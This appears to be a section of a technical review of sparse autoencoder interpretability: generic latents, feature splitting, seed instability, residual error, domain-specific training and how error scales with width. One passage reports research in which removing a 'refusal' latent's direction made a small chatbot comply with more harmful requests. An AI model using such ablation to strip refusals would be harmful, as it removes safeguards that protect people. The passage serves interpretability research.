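### How much of the budget generic patterns use

The most generic patterns use only a small part of a dictionary's width, although O'Neill and colleagues' claim could give the impression that generic patterns fill most of it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope dictionaries. Some of these latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others respond to parts of speech, or promote next tokens that begin with a particular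 letter.

These latents reflect something in the language model. When Sun and colleagues removed the latents' directions from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left, almost no latents of this kind appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of less active latents did not have this effect.

Their figures for one late layer of Gemma-2-2B imply that about 0.75% of latents fired on at least a tenth of tokens. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that is about 120 latents, which together would make up at least 12 of the active latents on an average token. Very generic patterns may therefore compete with other concepts more for the active latents on each token (L0) than for places in the dictionary (width).

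Many of them also come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Latent activations can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can vary in both directions.

### Feature splitting

Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary cover concepts that a smaller dictionary already had, instead of missing ones. Often, several narrower latents replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The narrower latents point in similar directions to the original latent but respond to more specific things.

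San Francisco's share of the dictionary stayed at roughly one in every million live latents. Michaud and colleagues' model predicts a constant share under harmful tiling. But a constant share could also mean that San Francisco covers many separate concepts, and that larger dictionaries have latents for rarer ones. The latents closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge support this second explanation, since they include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are different places.

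Some latents in the larger dictionaries had no more general counterpart in the smallest one. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents for earthquakes in the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries, but nothing related among the nearest latents in the 1-million dictionary.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes stitching, a method for telling new latents from finer versions of old ones. It inserts a latent from a wide dictionary into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information that the narrow dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates something the narrow dictionary already represents and should replace an old latent. Both kinds appeared at every step up in width in tests on GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 12,288 latents.

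A latent can also be specific without representing anything new. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of which are active at a time. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so a wider dictionary may use its extra latents for combinations of concepts it already represented.

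The study looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary's latents. This second autoencoder split an "Einstein" latent into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A survey like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet would count that latent as coverage of Einstein, although a dictionary with fewer latents might have described Einstein with several more general ones.

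### Latents that persist in wider dictionaries

Peng and colleagues found that most latents in a narrow dictionary persisted in wider ones. Most would have disappeared if splitting were the main effect of extra width. They studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, usually to search for similar texts. Using 90 million texts, they trained TopK dictionaries whose widths doubled from 512 to 131,072 latents.

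A latent's direction counted as persistent if every wider dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions were persistent for one model and 69.4% for the other. Matching latents by when they fire instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the recovery theorem predicts. The wider dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller dictionaries, plus a longer tail of narrow latents.

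Some latents in the narrower dictionaries mixed concepts that the widest dictionary separated. For example, one latent responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers robot franchise. The widest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, had separate latents for the franchise and for electrical transformers.

Peng and colleagues also found broad latents that disappeared and then returned as dictionary size increased. In a dictionary with 512 latents, one latent for the prefix "a" detected at least 88% of test inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, each of these longer prefixes had its own latent, and the latent for "a" detected only 24% to 39% of those inputs. In much larger dictionaries, detection of "a" improved again.

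The temporary loss disappeared when they raised k in the narrower dictionaries to 128, the value they had used for the widest ones. Too low an L0 therefore seems to have caused this case of splitting.

For prefixes, places and biological species, the dictionaries detected both general and specific categories best at the two largest widths. The widest dictionary for one model also contained chains of latents such as "Music", "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) were less optimistic about image models, where they found that absorption systematically damages the relationship between general and specific latents. This includes a milder form of absorption, in which the general latent only weakens as the specific one gets stronger.

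Peng and colleagues then tested how much the latents depend on the training text. They trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in a dictionary trained on a different collection. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, produced fewer matches, usually about 1% and at most 15%.

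Directions that were frequent in both collections were more likely to match, which fits the idea that training text determines which concepts get a latent. But the text may not cause all of the differences, because dictionaries trained on identical text also differ.

### Differences between random seeds

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other dictionary. On the small model Pythia-160M, two dictionaries with 32,768 latents shared 42%. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,072 latents shared 30%.

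When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. In total, about 100,000 latents appeared only once, roughly three times the number in a single dictionary. Some of these had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in another dictionary responded to word fragments.

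A specialised concept can therefore have a latent in one dictionary but not in another with the same width and training text. More latents might make room for it in both, but its absence from a single dictionary may be partly due to chance.

The effect of frequency is less clear. The latents that fired most often appeared in all nine dictionaries, and those that fired least often tended to appear in only one, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones. Overlap between the dictionaries fell as they got wider and rose with longer training.

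A larger experiment suggests that many unshared latents are not separate concepts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a latent in one dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

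Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents therefore fired about once in 560 tokens, which is still far more often than the names missing from the Claude dictionaries appear. Explanations of unstable latents were more likely to mention word fragments. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents.

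The individual directions of unstable latents changed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the seed can determine which set a dictionary learns. The 100,000 latents that appeared only once in Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries therefore probably represent far fewer than 100,000 extra concepts.

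More training text reduced the instability, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Raising k from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. ReLU dictionaries had almost no unstable latents, but they explained less of the variance. Choi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Pythia-160M. At an L0 of about 32, matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.78 for TopK, while ReLU explained 84% of the variance and TopK 90%.

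### What the residual error contains

Concepts missing from a dictionary might be found in its residual error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how well a linear function of the original activation could predict this error, using dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the dictionary, the function predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error. Another linear function predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

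Missing concepts would make the error linearly predictable from the activation. If a model has a direction for tennis but the dictionary has no latent for it, the tennis part of the activation ends up in the error. A linear function can predict that part by projecting the activation onto the tennis direction.

But a dictionary that reproduces every concept at 90% of its strength also has a perfectly predictable error, equal to 0.1 times the activation. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. If uniform shrinkage were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine of 1. Engels and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.5, so uniform shrinkage cannot be the full explanation, but some concepts could still shrink more than others.

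Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts:

x − x̂ = missing concepts + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a sum of a few directions, such as noise. The introduced error comes from concepts that have a latent but are reconstructed with the wrong strength or direction. Engels and colleagues argue that a linear function mostly predicts the missing concepts and the dense part, so even on their account, predictable error includes more than missing concepts.

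Their comparison of different widths gives better evidence that some concepts are missing. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, with L0 held roughly constant, the predictable error fell as dictionaries got wider, while the unpredictable error stayed about the same. The fall suggests the wider dictionaries had learned concepts the narrower ones lacked. But the trends also implied that adding latents would never eliminate either kind of error. Wide and narrow dictionaries also had the most trouble with largely the same tokens.

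The two kinds of error looked more alike when Engels and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on each. The one trained on the predictable error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents were only slightly easier to interpret. If the predictable error consisted mainly of missing concepts and the unpredictable error contained almost none, these differences would probably have been larger.

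They also tested the method on artificial activations made from an existing dictionary's latents, with controlled amounts of added noise. Its estimates closely followed the amount of noise. But on sums of 100,000 random directions, the method gave misleading results even without noise. The amount of predictable error is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts are missing, unless the missing concepts resemble those that dictionaries have already learned.

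## Experiments that change the training text

If frequency decides which concepts get latents, researchers should be able to change a dictionary's contents by changing its training text, without adding latents. Experiments with medical, chat and physics text show that they can. The implications for the latent budget are less clear, because new text changes both the number of examples of each concept and the competition for latents.

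### The medical-text study

O'Neill and colleagues' main evidence for their claim comes from medical exam questions. They combined six public datasets into about 195,000 examples, or roughly 50 million tokens. About 94% of the examples came from MedMCQA, a dataset of medical entrance exam questions. Each example joined a question, its answer options, the correct answer and any explanation into one text. They kept the layout the same so that the dictionaries would not need many latents to represent it.

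They trained JumpReLU dictionaries for 49 million tokens on activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the smaller model, they used widths of 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁶ (65,536) and a target L0 of 20. For the larger one, they used every power of two from 2¹⁴ to 2²⁰ (about 1 million), with L0 targets that rose with width from 20 to about 650. They compared these with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Google had trained on general text.

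The medical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more variance across the whole range of L0. They also scored higher on loss recovered, and their reconstructions were closer in direction to the original activations.

O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini use 40 examples to explain what activated each latent. A language model then used the explanation to predict which other texts would activate the latent, and an F1 score measured the accuracy of its predictions. The medical dictionaries had latents for infectious mononucleosis (F1 of 1.00), taste (0.94) and the hair cells of the inner ear (0.91). The examples from Gemma Scope included latents for the word "often" (0.98), forms of "get" (0.99) and the articles "a" and "an" (0.94).

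The two lists differ less than these examples suggest. The published list of medical latents also includes one for negation, one for words such as "except" and one for the letters "lapse" in "prolapse". The Gemma Scope list includes latents for medical images and for blockages. Scores on both lists average about 0.95, so the general latents shown are as easy to explain as the medical ones and differ only in subject. Both lists are short selections, so they can't show how many medical concepts each dictionary covers. O'Neill and colleagues did not measure coverage on a list of diseases or drugs, which would have tested their claim most directly.

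O'Neill and colleagues also used a linear function to predict the residual error from the activation, following Engels and colleagues. Both the size of the error and the error itself were less predictable for the medical dictionaries. O'Neill and colleagues take this to mean that these dictionaries had learned most of the linear structure in the text, leaving a smaller and more purely non-linear error.

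Their third measure complicates this reading. They add the best linear prediction of the error back to the reconstruction, then calculate how much of the activation's variance remains unexplained. This figure was higher for the medical dictionaries. Because it is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, a higher value means that the non-linear part of the error was larger, even if the total error was smaller. According to Engels and colleagues, dictionaries introduce much of that part themselves by reconstructing concepts with the wrong strength or direction. The medical dictionaries may therefore have missed fewer concepts but been less accurate in reconstructing the ones they captured.

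### Problems with the medical comparison

O'Neill and colleagues do not describe a held-out set of medical text. They scored the explanations on 49 million tokens from the same collection they had used for training. They could have held back only about 1 million of the 50 million tokens available. They tested each latent's explanation on examples that GPT-4o-mini had not seen, but the dictionary may have been trained on all of them.

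Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the training activations contain far more numbers than the dictionaries have weights. A more plausible worry is that the dictionaries fitted the layout and style of exam questions. Testing them on hospital notes or medical articles would show how much of the gain carries over to other medical text.

Both sets of dictionaries were tested on medical text, the kind used to train the medical dictionaries but not the Gemma Scope ones. The interpretability scores also compare a medical dictionary of about 65,000 latents with a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 32,000, so the effect of training text can't be separated from that of width. These scores exclude latents with fewer than 250 activating examples, so they provide little evidence about the rarest medical concepts.

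The two sets of dictionaries also came from different training pipelines. O'Neill and colleagues penalised departures from a target L0 and used 49 million tokens, while the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries used 16 billion. How text is fed to the language model can also matter a great deal. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) worked with models trained to follow instructions. They processed examples in sequence, in a form closer to the models' own training data, instead of packing unrelated texts into shared blocks. Reconstruction error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.65 with their method and 5.20 with the baseline.

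The experiment lacks a control dictionary trained on 49 million tokens of general text with the same pipeline, width and L0. Testing this dictionary and the medical one on unseen medical and general text would isolate the effect of the training text. The medical dictionary would probably still have an advantage, since a general dictionary trained on so few tokens is unlikely to beat Gemma Scope on medical questions, but the size of that advantage might change considerably.

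Even with this control, the study would not show that a shortage of latents caused the difference. If the medical gain comes from relieving a shortage, it should shrink as both dictionaries get wider. O'Neill and colleagues describe a similar gain across all L0 values, which for Gemma-2-9B come from dictionaries with widths between 16,384 and about 1 million. That is some evidence for another cause, such as the match between training text and test text, but it isn't decisive, because a shortage would shrink slowly with width if concept frequency falls very gradually with rank.

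Two other claims lack reported results. O'Neill and colleagues write in their discussion that steering experiments "confirm" that medical latents give more precise control over the model, but they describe no steering method and give no scores. Their February 2025 summary of the work gives no scores either. The abstract also mentions human evaluations, but the methods section describes only automated ones.

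### A matched comparison on chat text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of control missing from the medical study, but for chat, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two dictionaries on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chatbot model. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. They also wrapped the Pile texts in the formatting of a user's message, so that both dictionaries would be trained on chat formatting.

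| Training text | Variance explained on chats | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each dictionary did about six or seven percentage points better on the kind of text it was trained on. The chat dictionary did hardly any better on chats than the Pile dictionary did on the Pile, so the advantage seems to come from familiarity rather than specialisation. However, chatbot conversations cover many subjects, and a narrower field might give a different result. The test was also small, with 20 passages of 2,048 tokens for each kind of text.

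Kissane and colleagues then looked for the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues had found a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. Kissane and colleagues calculated this direction from 64 pairs of instructions and tried to rebuild it from each dictionary's latents.

One latent in the chat dictionary approximated the refusal direction well on its own, and it took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better. The two chat latents that contributed most to refusal fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. One of the corresponding Pile latents fired on line breaks, often in chemistry text.

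The chat latent also affected the model's behaviour. When Kissane and colleagues removed its direction from the activations at every layer, the model complied with more of the 100 harmful requests tested than when they removed the closest Pile latent. Removing the chat latent's direction also worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction.

The latent closest to refusal in the Pile dictionary fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to represent harmful subjects rather than harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are rare in the Pile, where harmful subjects are common, so using one of the 32,768 latents to represent such requests would be a poor use of the budget.

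A fixed latent budget could explain this, but so could a lack of examples. If the Pile contains almost no harmful instructions, even a million latents might not be enough. Kissane and colleagues propose testing wider dictionaries but did not train any. They also trained only one dictionary for each combination of text and model. Paulo and Belrose showed that a different random seed can change which latents a dictionary learns, so a single missing latent may be due to chance.

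Additional runs make chance a less likely explanation. A dictionary trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did. So did one trained on chats using activations from the base model, Qwen before its chat training. The training text therefore mattered more than whether the activations came from the chat model. Google DeepMind later trained dictionaries on chat data too.

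### Three ways to specialise a dictionary

Someone who already has a general dictionary doesn't have to start again to cover a new field. There are three main recipes:

- **Training from scratch** uses only text from the field, as in the medical study.
- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of the general dictionary on text from the field.
- **Adding a second dictionary** leaves the general one unchanged. The second dictionary learns to predict the first one's residual error on text from the field, and the final reconstruction is the sum of both outputs.

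A 2024 forum study compared all three methods on Gemma 2B, using textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics. Each subject had 1 million to 10 million tokens. Fine-tuning and training from scratch preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the add-on did. The dictionaries trained from scratch did this with an eighth as many latents as the fine-tuned ones, which is good evidence that narrow text needs a smaller dictionary.

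The add-on's latents, though, fired much less often on ordinary web text and were less similar to latents in the general dictionary. Fine-tuning barely changed the encoder, so each latent still fired on almost the same text and kept its interpretation. A dictionary can therefore get better at reconstructing activations on physics or biology text without learning to detect anything new in those subjects.

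In a blind test, two people rated 100 random latents from the college mathematics add-on and 100 from the college mathematics dictionary trained from scratch. They judged the add-on's latents more specific to mathematics on average, and the biology results were similar. The ratings were subjective and the study used only one language model, so the ranking may not hold for other raters or models. The add-on also has an advantage in finding rare concepts, because the general dictionary already accounts for most of the common ones.

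### Fine-tuning on retrieved text

A small field may not have millions of tokens of suitable text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, start from a small sample and search a large general collection for similar text. They then fine-tune a general dictionary on what they find and call the result a Specialized SAE.

For physics, they started with only 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They tried three ways of choosing text:

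- **BM25** scores documents by the words they share with the sample, giving more weight to unusual words.
- **Dense retrieval** turns each text into a vector with a language model and picks those closest to the sample, so it can find related text that uses different words.
- **TracIn** estimates how useful a text would be for training. It calculates the change to the dictionary's weights that would reduce the loss on the text, does the same for the sample, and checks whether the two changes point the same way. Because this is expensive, Muhamed and colleagues used it only to rerank text that one of the other methods had already found.

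One study fine-tuned copies of a general dictionary of 16,384 latents, one on each selection of text and one on ordinary OpenWebText. The copies had the same width and starting point, unlike the dictionaries compared in the medical study. On separate physics papers, every copy fine-tuned on a selection preserved the language model's predictions better than the one fine-tuned on OpenWebText. Reranking with TracIn worked best, but only slightly better than dense retrieval alone.

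A second test used physics instructions, which have a different format, and the dictionaries trained on text selected with BM25 did much worse on it. Repeated training on the small sample improved results on physics papers but worsened them on the instructions, which Muhamed and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the layout of the text. The medical dictionaries could have had the same problem without the published scores showing it, because their exam questions were uniformly formatted.

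To see whether the gains extended to rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens whose predicted probability each latent raises most. They counted how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one latent's list. The dictionary fine-tuned on text from dense retrieval covered a much larger share of rare tokens than the one fine-tuned on ordinary web text, and many of the extra tokens were physics terms. This is a rough measure of coverage, since a latent that promotes "boson" need not fire whenever the text is about bosons. Still, fine-tuning on more relevant text seems to have helped the dictionary cover rarer vocabulary without adding latents.

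Muhamed and colleagues also tested how far relevant text can make up for missing latents. They used a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, that tells professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in its training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. They used dictionaries to find the latents behind this shortcut and switched them off. They then measured accuracy on whichever of four groups, such as male nurses, had the lowest accuracy.

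| Dictionary | Latents | Accuracy on the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | – | 24.4% |
| General | 32,768 | 76.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 32,768 | 88.5% |
| General, cut down | 4,096 | 48.6% |
| Cut down, then fine-tuned on biographies | 4,096 | 78.8% |

The fine-tuning text was 8 million tokens retrieved from the Pile, starting from five biographies. A dictionary of 4,096 latents fine-tuned on this text did slightly better than a general dictionary with eight times as many latents.

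This result supports O'Neill and colleagues' advice less directly than it seems to, because the cut-down dictionary was a weak starting point. Muhamed and colleagues made it by keeping the first 4,096 latents and deleting the rest, with no further training to let the remaining latents adjust. Some extra training on any text might have repaired much of the damage. They would have needed to fine-tune the cut-down dictionary on ordinary text as well to separate this repair from specialisation. The advantage at full width also almost vanished, to 89.5% against 89.0%, when they retrained the classifier after switching the latents off.

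### The tilted loss

Even within physics text, some concepts are much more common than others, and the usual loss still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also changed how training averages the loss. If a batch has N examples with losses L₁ to L_N, the tilted loss is

(1/t) · log[(e^(t·L₁) + e^(t·L₂) + … + e^(t·L_N)) / N]

The number t sets how much weight the worst-reconstructed examples get. The formula gives the average loss in the batch when t is close to zero and the largest loss when t is very large.

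Suppose 99 of 100 examples have a loss of 1 and the last has a loss of 5. In an ordinary average, the last example has 1% of the influence on the next update. With t = 1, its influence rises to 36%, and with t = 2, it rises to 97%. If its loss is high because the dictionary lacks a latent for a rare concept, this added influence pushes training strongly toward learning one.

Some activations may have a high loss even without a rare concept, because they are noisy or contain many common concepts at once. The tilted loss gives these activations extra weight too.

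Muhamed and colleagues tried an extreme setting, t = 10⁹, on a tiny model trained on children's stories, with dictionaries of only 64 latents. The tilted dictionary had a slightly higher average error but a lower maximum error. It also reconstructed rare tokens more accurately, and its directions were more spread out.

In fine-tuning on physics text, a larger tilt shifted more of the dictionary's token coverage towards rare tokens. Each dictionary's total coverage was scaled to one, so this comparison shows how coverage was distributed, not how many rare tokens each dictionary covered.

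Many latents in the tilted dictionaries fired more broadly, each covering a range of common and rare concepts, while some became more specialised. The dictionaries therefore don't seem to have gained this coverage simply by giving each rare concept its own latent. Muhamed and colleagues describe a trade-off in which tilting makes a dictionary better for detecting that something rare is present but worse for controlling one precise concept.

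Explanations of tilted latents predicted their activity better than explanations of latents from the web-text baseline. Fine-tuning on physics text without the tilted loss improved reconstruction but not how well explanations predicted activity. O'Neill and colleagues' claim that specialised text makes latents easier to interpret therefore doesn't hold for every training method.

### Adding a second dictionary

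Fine-tuning also makes the dictionary much worse at everything else. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* while testing their version of the add-on recipe. They started with a general dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B and specialised it for United Nations debates, chemistry and Russian, using 1 billion tokens for each. The add-on had only 1,024 latents, with about 5 active per token compared with 50 in the general dictionary. They gave it no constant term, so it changes the reconstruction only when one of its latents fires.

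They also tried putting 1,024 new latents directly into the general dictionary and training only those. In a fourth method, stitching, they fine-tuned a copy of the general dictionary and transferred the 1,024 latents that had changed most. The table shows the share of variance explained. The last column gives the range on general text after specialising for each of the three fields.

| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text |
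|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dictionary alone | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Add-on dictionary | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| New latents in the general dictionary | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Stitching | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Fine-tuning all latents | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45–0.52 |

Fine-tuning gave by far the best reconstruction of each field without adding any latents. The general dictionary was therefore wide enough for chemistry alone. It scored poorly on chemistry because its latents represented other things or were fitted to other text.

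The drop on general text is what one would expect if specialised concepts had taken latents from general ones. But a dictionary can also lose general concepts when it has enough latents for both, because nothing in its new training rewards keeping them. Koriagin and colleagues tried fine-tuning on mixtures of general and specialised text, which should prevent this kind of forgetting, and still found a worse balance between performance on the two than with the add-on. That is better evidence of competition for latents, although the add-on had 1,024 extra ones.

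The fine-tuned dictionaries also explained more variance on their own fields than the general dictionary did on general text (0.83 to 0.85, against 0.72). In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the two dictionaries scored about the same on their home text. A likely reason for the difference is that UN debates and chemistry problems vary much less than chatbot conversations, so the same number of latents can describe them more fully. This supports the idea that specialising frees up latents, as long as the field is narrow.

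Extra active latents explain little of the add-on's success. Raising the number of latents active per token from 5 to 50 increased variance explained on UN debates only from 0.774 to 0.798. Koriagin and colleagues didn't train an add-on of the same size on additional general text, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from simply having 1,024 more latents.

The low starting score for Russian probably reflects missing examples more than a shortage of latents, because the general dictionary was trained on mainly English educational web pages. On Japanese, the general dictionary explained 0.35 of the variance, and an add-on raised this to 0.70. When Koriagin and colleagues started from a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B instead, the Russian score started at 0.66 and rose only to 0.71.

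As in the forum study, the add-on's latents were less similar to existing ones than the new latents from the other methods were. One add-on latent, for example, responded to oxygen in chemistry, while the general dictionary's three closest latents responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Such examples suggest that the add-on learned concepts the general dictionary lacked. It may also have learned to correct existing latents that fire too weakly on chemistry text, since the residual error includes these mistakes.

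Even a small add-on needs a lot of training text. Add-ons trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could activate in the wrong places and reduce variance explained on general text by up to 31%. Those trained on more than about 200 million tokens reduced it by less than 1%. Three add-ons could also work at the same time with little interference.

Another option is to mix extra text on the chosen subject into the general training text. Anthropic did this because even its dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. After the team added synthetic text on the subject, the latent most useful for recognising harmful biology requests responded to text about modifying pathogens. Anthropic presented this result as preliminary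 and did not report which other concepts, if any, lost their latents.

### How much data, and which data

Training on medical text may have helped O'Neill and colleagues partly because their dataset was small. The medical term in the earlier worked example would appear about 490 times in 49 million tokens of web text, but about 49,000 times in the same amount of medical text. The choice of field therefore matters even when the autoencoder has plenty of latents.

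Ghosh and colleagues studied the amount of data separately, by training dictionaries on 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the activations from a stream of 500 million tokens of web text. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the smaller runs differed only in how much fresh data they saw. Their results make it risky to draw strong conclusions from individual latents in a run of about 50 million tokens, the size of the medical study.

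At 50 million tokens, 47% of the latents in a standard ReLU dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had a strict match in the dictionary trained on the full dataset, up from 28% at 5 million. This was a higher share than in the BatchTopK dictionaries described earlier. Looser matches could be misleading. In one pair, the latent from the 5-million-token dictionary responded to medical topics, especially cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. Dictionaries trained on narrow text may stabilize after fewer tokens than those trained on web text because narrow text contains fewer concepts, but nobody seems to have run the same test on medical text.

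The accuracy of automated explanations sometimes fell as the training data grew, and reconstruction levels off early. Latents could therefore score highly on both measures, as the medical study's main results show for its own latents, and still change considerably with more training.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested which activations to keep. Random sampling preserves the frequencies of concepts in the original text. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen, so it keeps fewer near-duplicates and more unusual cases. If frequent concepts crowd out rare ones, a more varied sample might help.

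Farthest-point sampling gave better automated explanations than random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but random sampling gave better reconstruction and did better on several tests that use the latents to change a model's behaviour. This may be partly because the farthest points are often the longest vectors. In the 5-million-token sample for Gemma-2-2B, the chosen activations were 29% longer than average. An activation's length is a poor guide to whether its token contains a rare concept, and Ghosh and colleagues did not measure coverage of rare concepts.

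Dictionaries can also be trained on text that the language model itself generates. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that these dictionaries agreed more closely across random seeds than those trained on instruction datasets, but less closely than those trained on web text. The training text can therefore affect how repeatable a dictionary is, as well as which subjects it covers.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually agree with one trained on all of it, provided that there is a single best dictionary and training gets close to it. The proof requires both samples to come from the same distribution. Medical text and web text have different distributions, so their best dictionaries may differ. Collecting more text of both kinds would make each dictionary more reliable, but not necessarily make the two more alike.

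## Experiments that change the dictionary's size, objective or structure

The most direct way to test whether sparse autoencoders miss concepts because they have too few latents is to add more. Wider dictionaries reliably have lower reconstruction error, but some designs leave thousands of the extra latents dead and still miss rare features. Other experiments keep the width fixed and change the loss, the rule for choosing active latents or the way the dictionary is divided. Most of these changes improve reconstruction or the representation of general concepts, but few studies have measured their effect on rare concepts.

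### How error falls with width

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to their error. For a dictionary with n latents, k of them active on each token, the share of variance left unexplained is

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k − 0.017·ln n − 0.042·ln k·ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k)

Only the part before the plus sign depends on width. Making a dictionary ten times as wide shrinks that part by 31% at k = 32 and by 40% at k = 128, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. The formula gives these values for the unexplained share:

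| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

At k = 32, a dictionary 128 times as wide lowers the unexplained share by 12 percentage points. Keeping the narrower dictionary and raising k to 128 achieves about two thirds of that reduction.

The bottom row is the error that widening the dictionary could never remove if the formula held at every width. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain it. But the formula must fail at some width, because an infinitely wide dictionary could have zero error.

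Gao and colleagues trained their widest dictionary, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. This result doesn't show how much of the increase came from concepts missing from the dictionary and how much from concepts it reconstructs badly. They also found that larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error at the same k.

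### Why lower error does not mean better coverage

A wider dictionary can describe each token in more detail even if it has learned no new concepts. Choosing 32 active latents out of 131,072 can convey about 426 bits of information, and choosing 32 out of 16.8 million can convey about 650. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare the errors of dictionaries of different widths. The extra latents could, for example, divide a common concept more finely, which would lower the error without representing any rare concepts.

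Error also levels off before rare latents have had many examples. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed to reach that point grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary ten times as wide would therefore train on about 4.5 times as much text, and its average latent would fire on fewer than half as many tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

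They also looked for particular concepts by checking how well the best single latent performed on each of 61 classification tasks. Wider dictionaries generally did better. But this test is meant for concepts researchers already expect to find, such as sentiment or the language of a text, and dictionaries rarely lack these.

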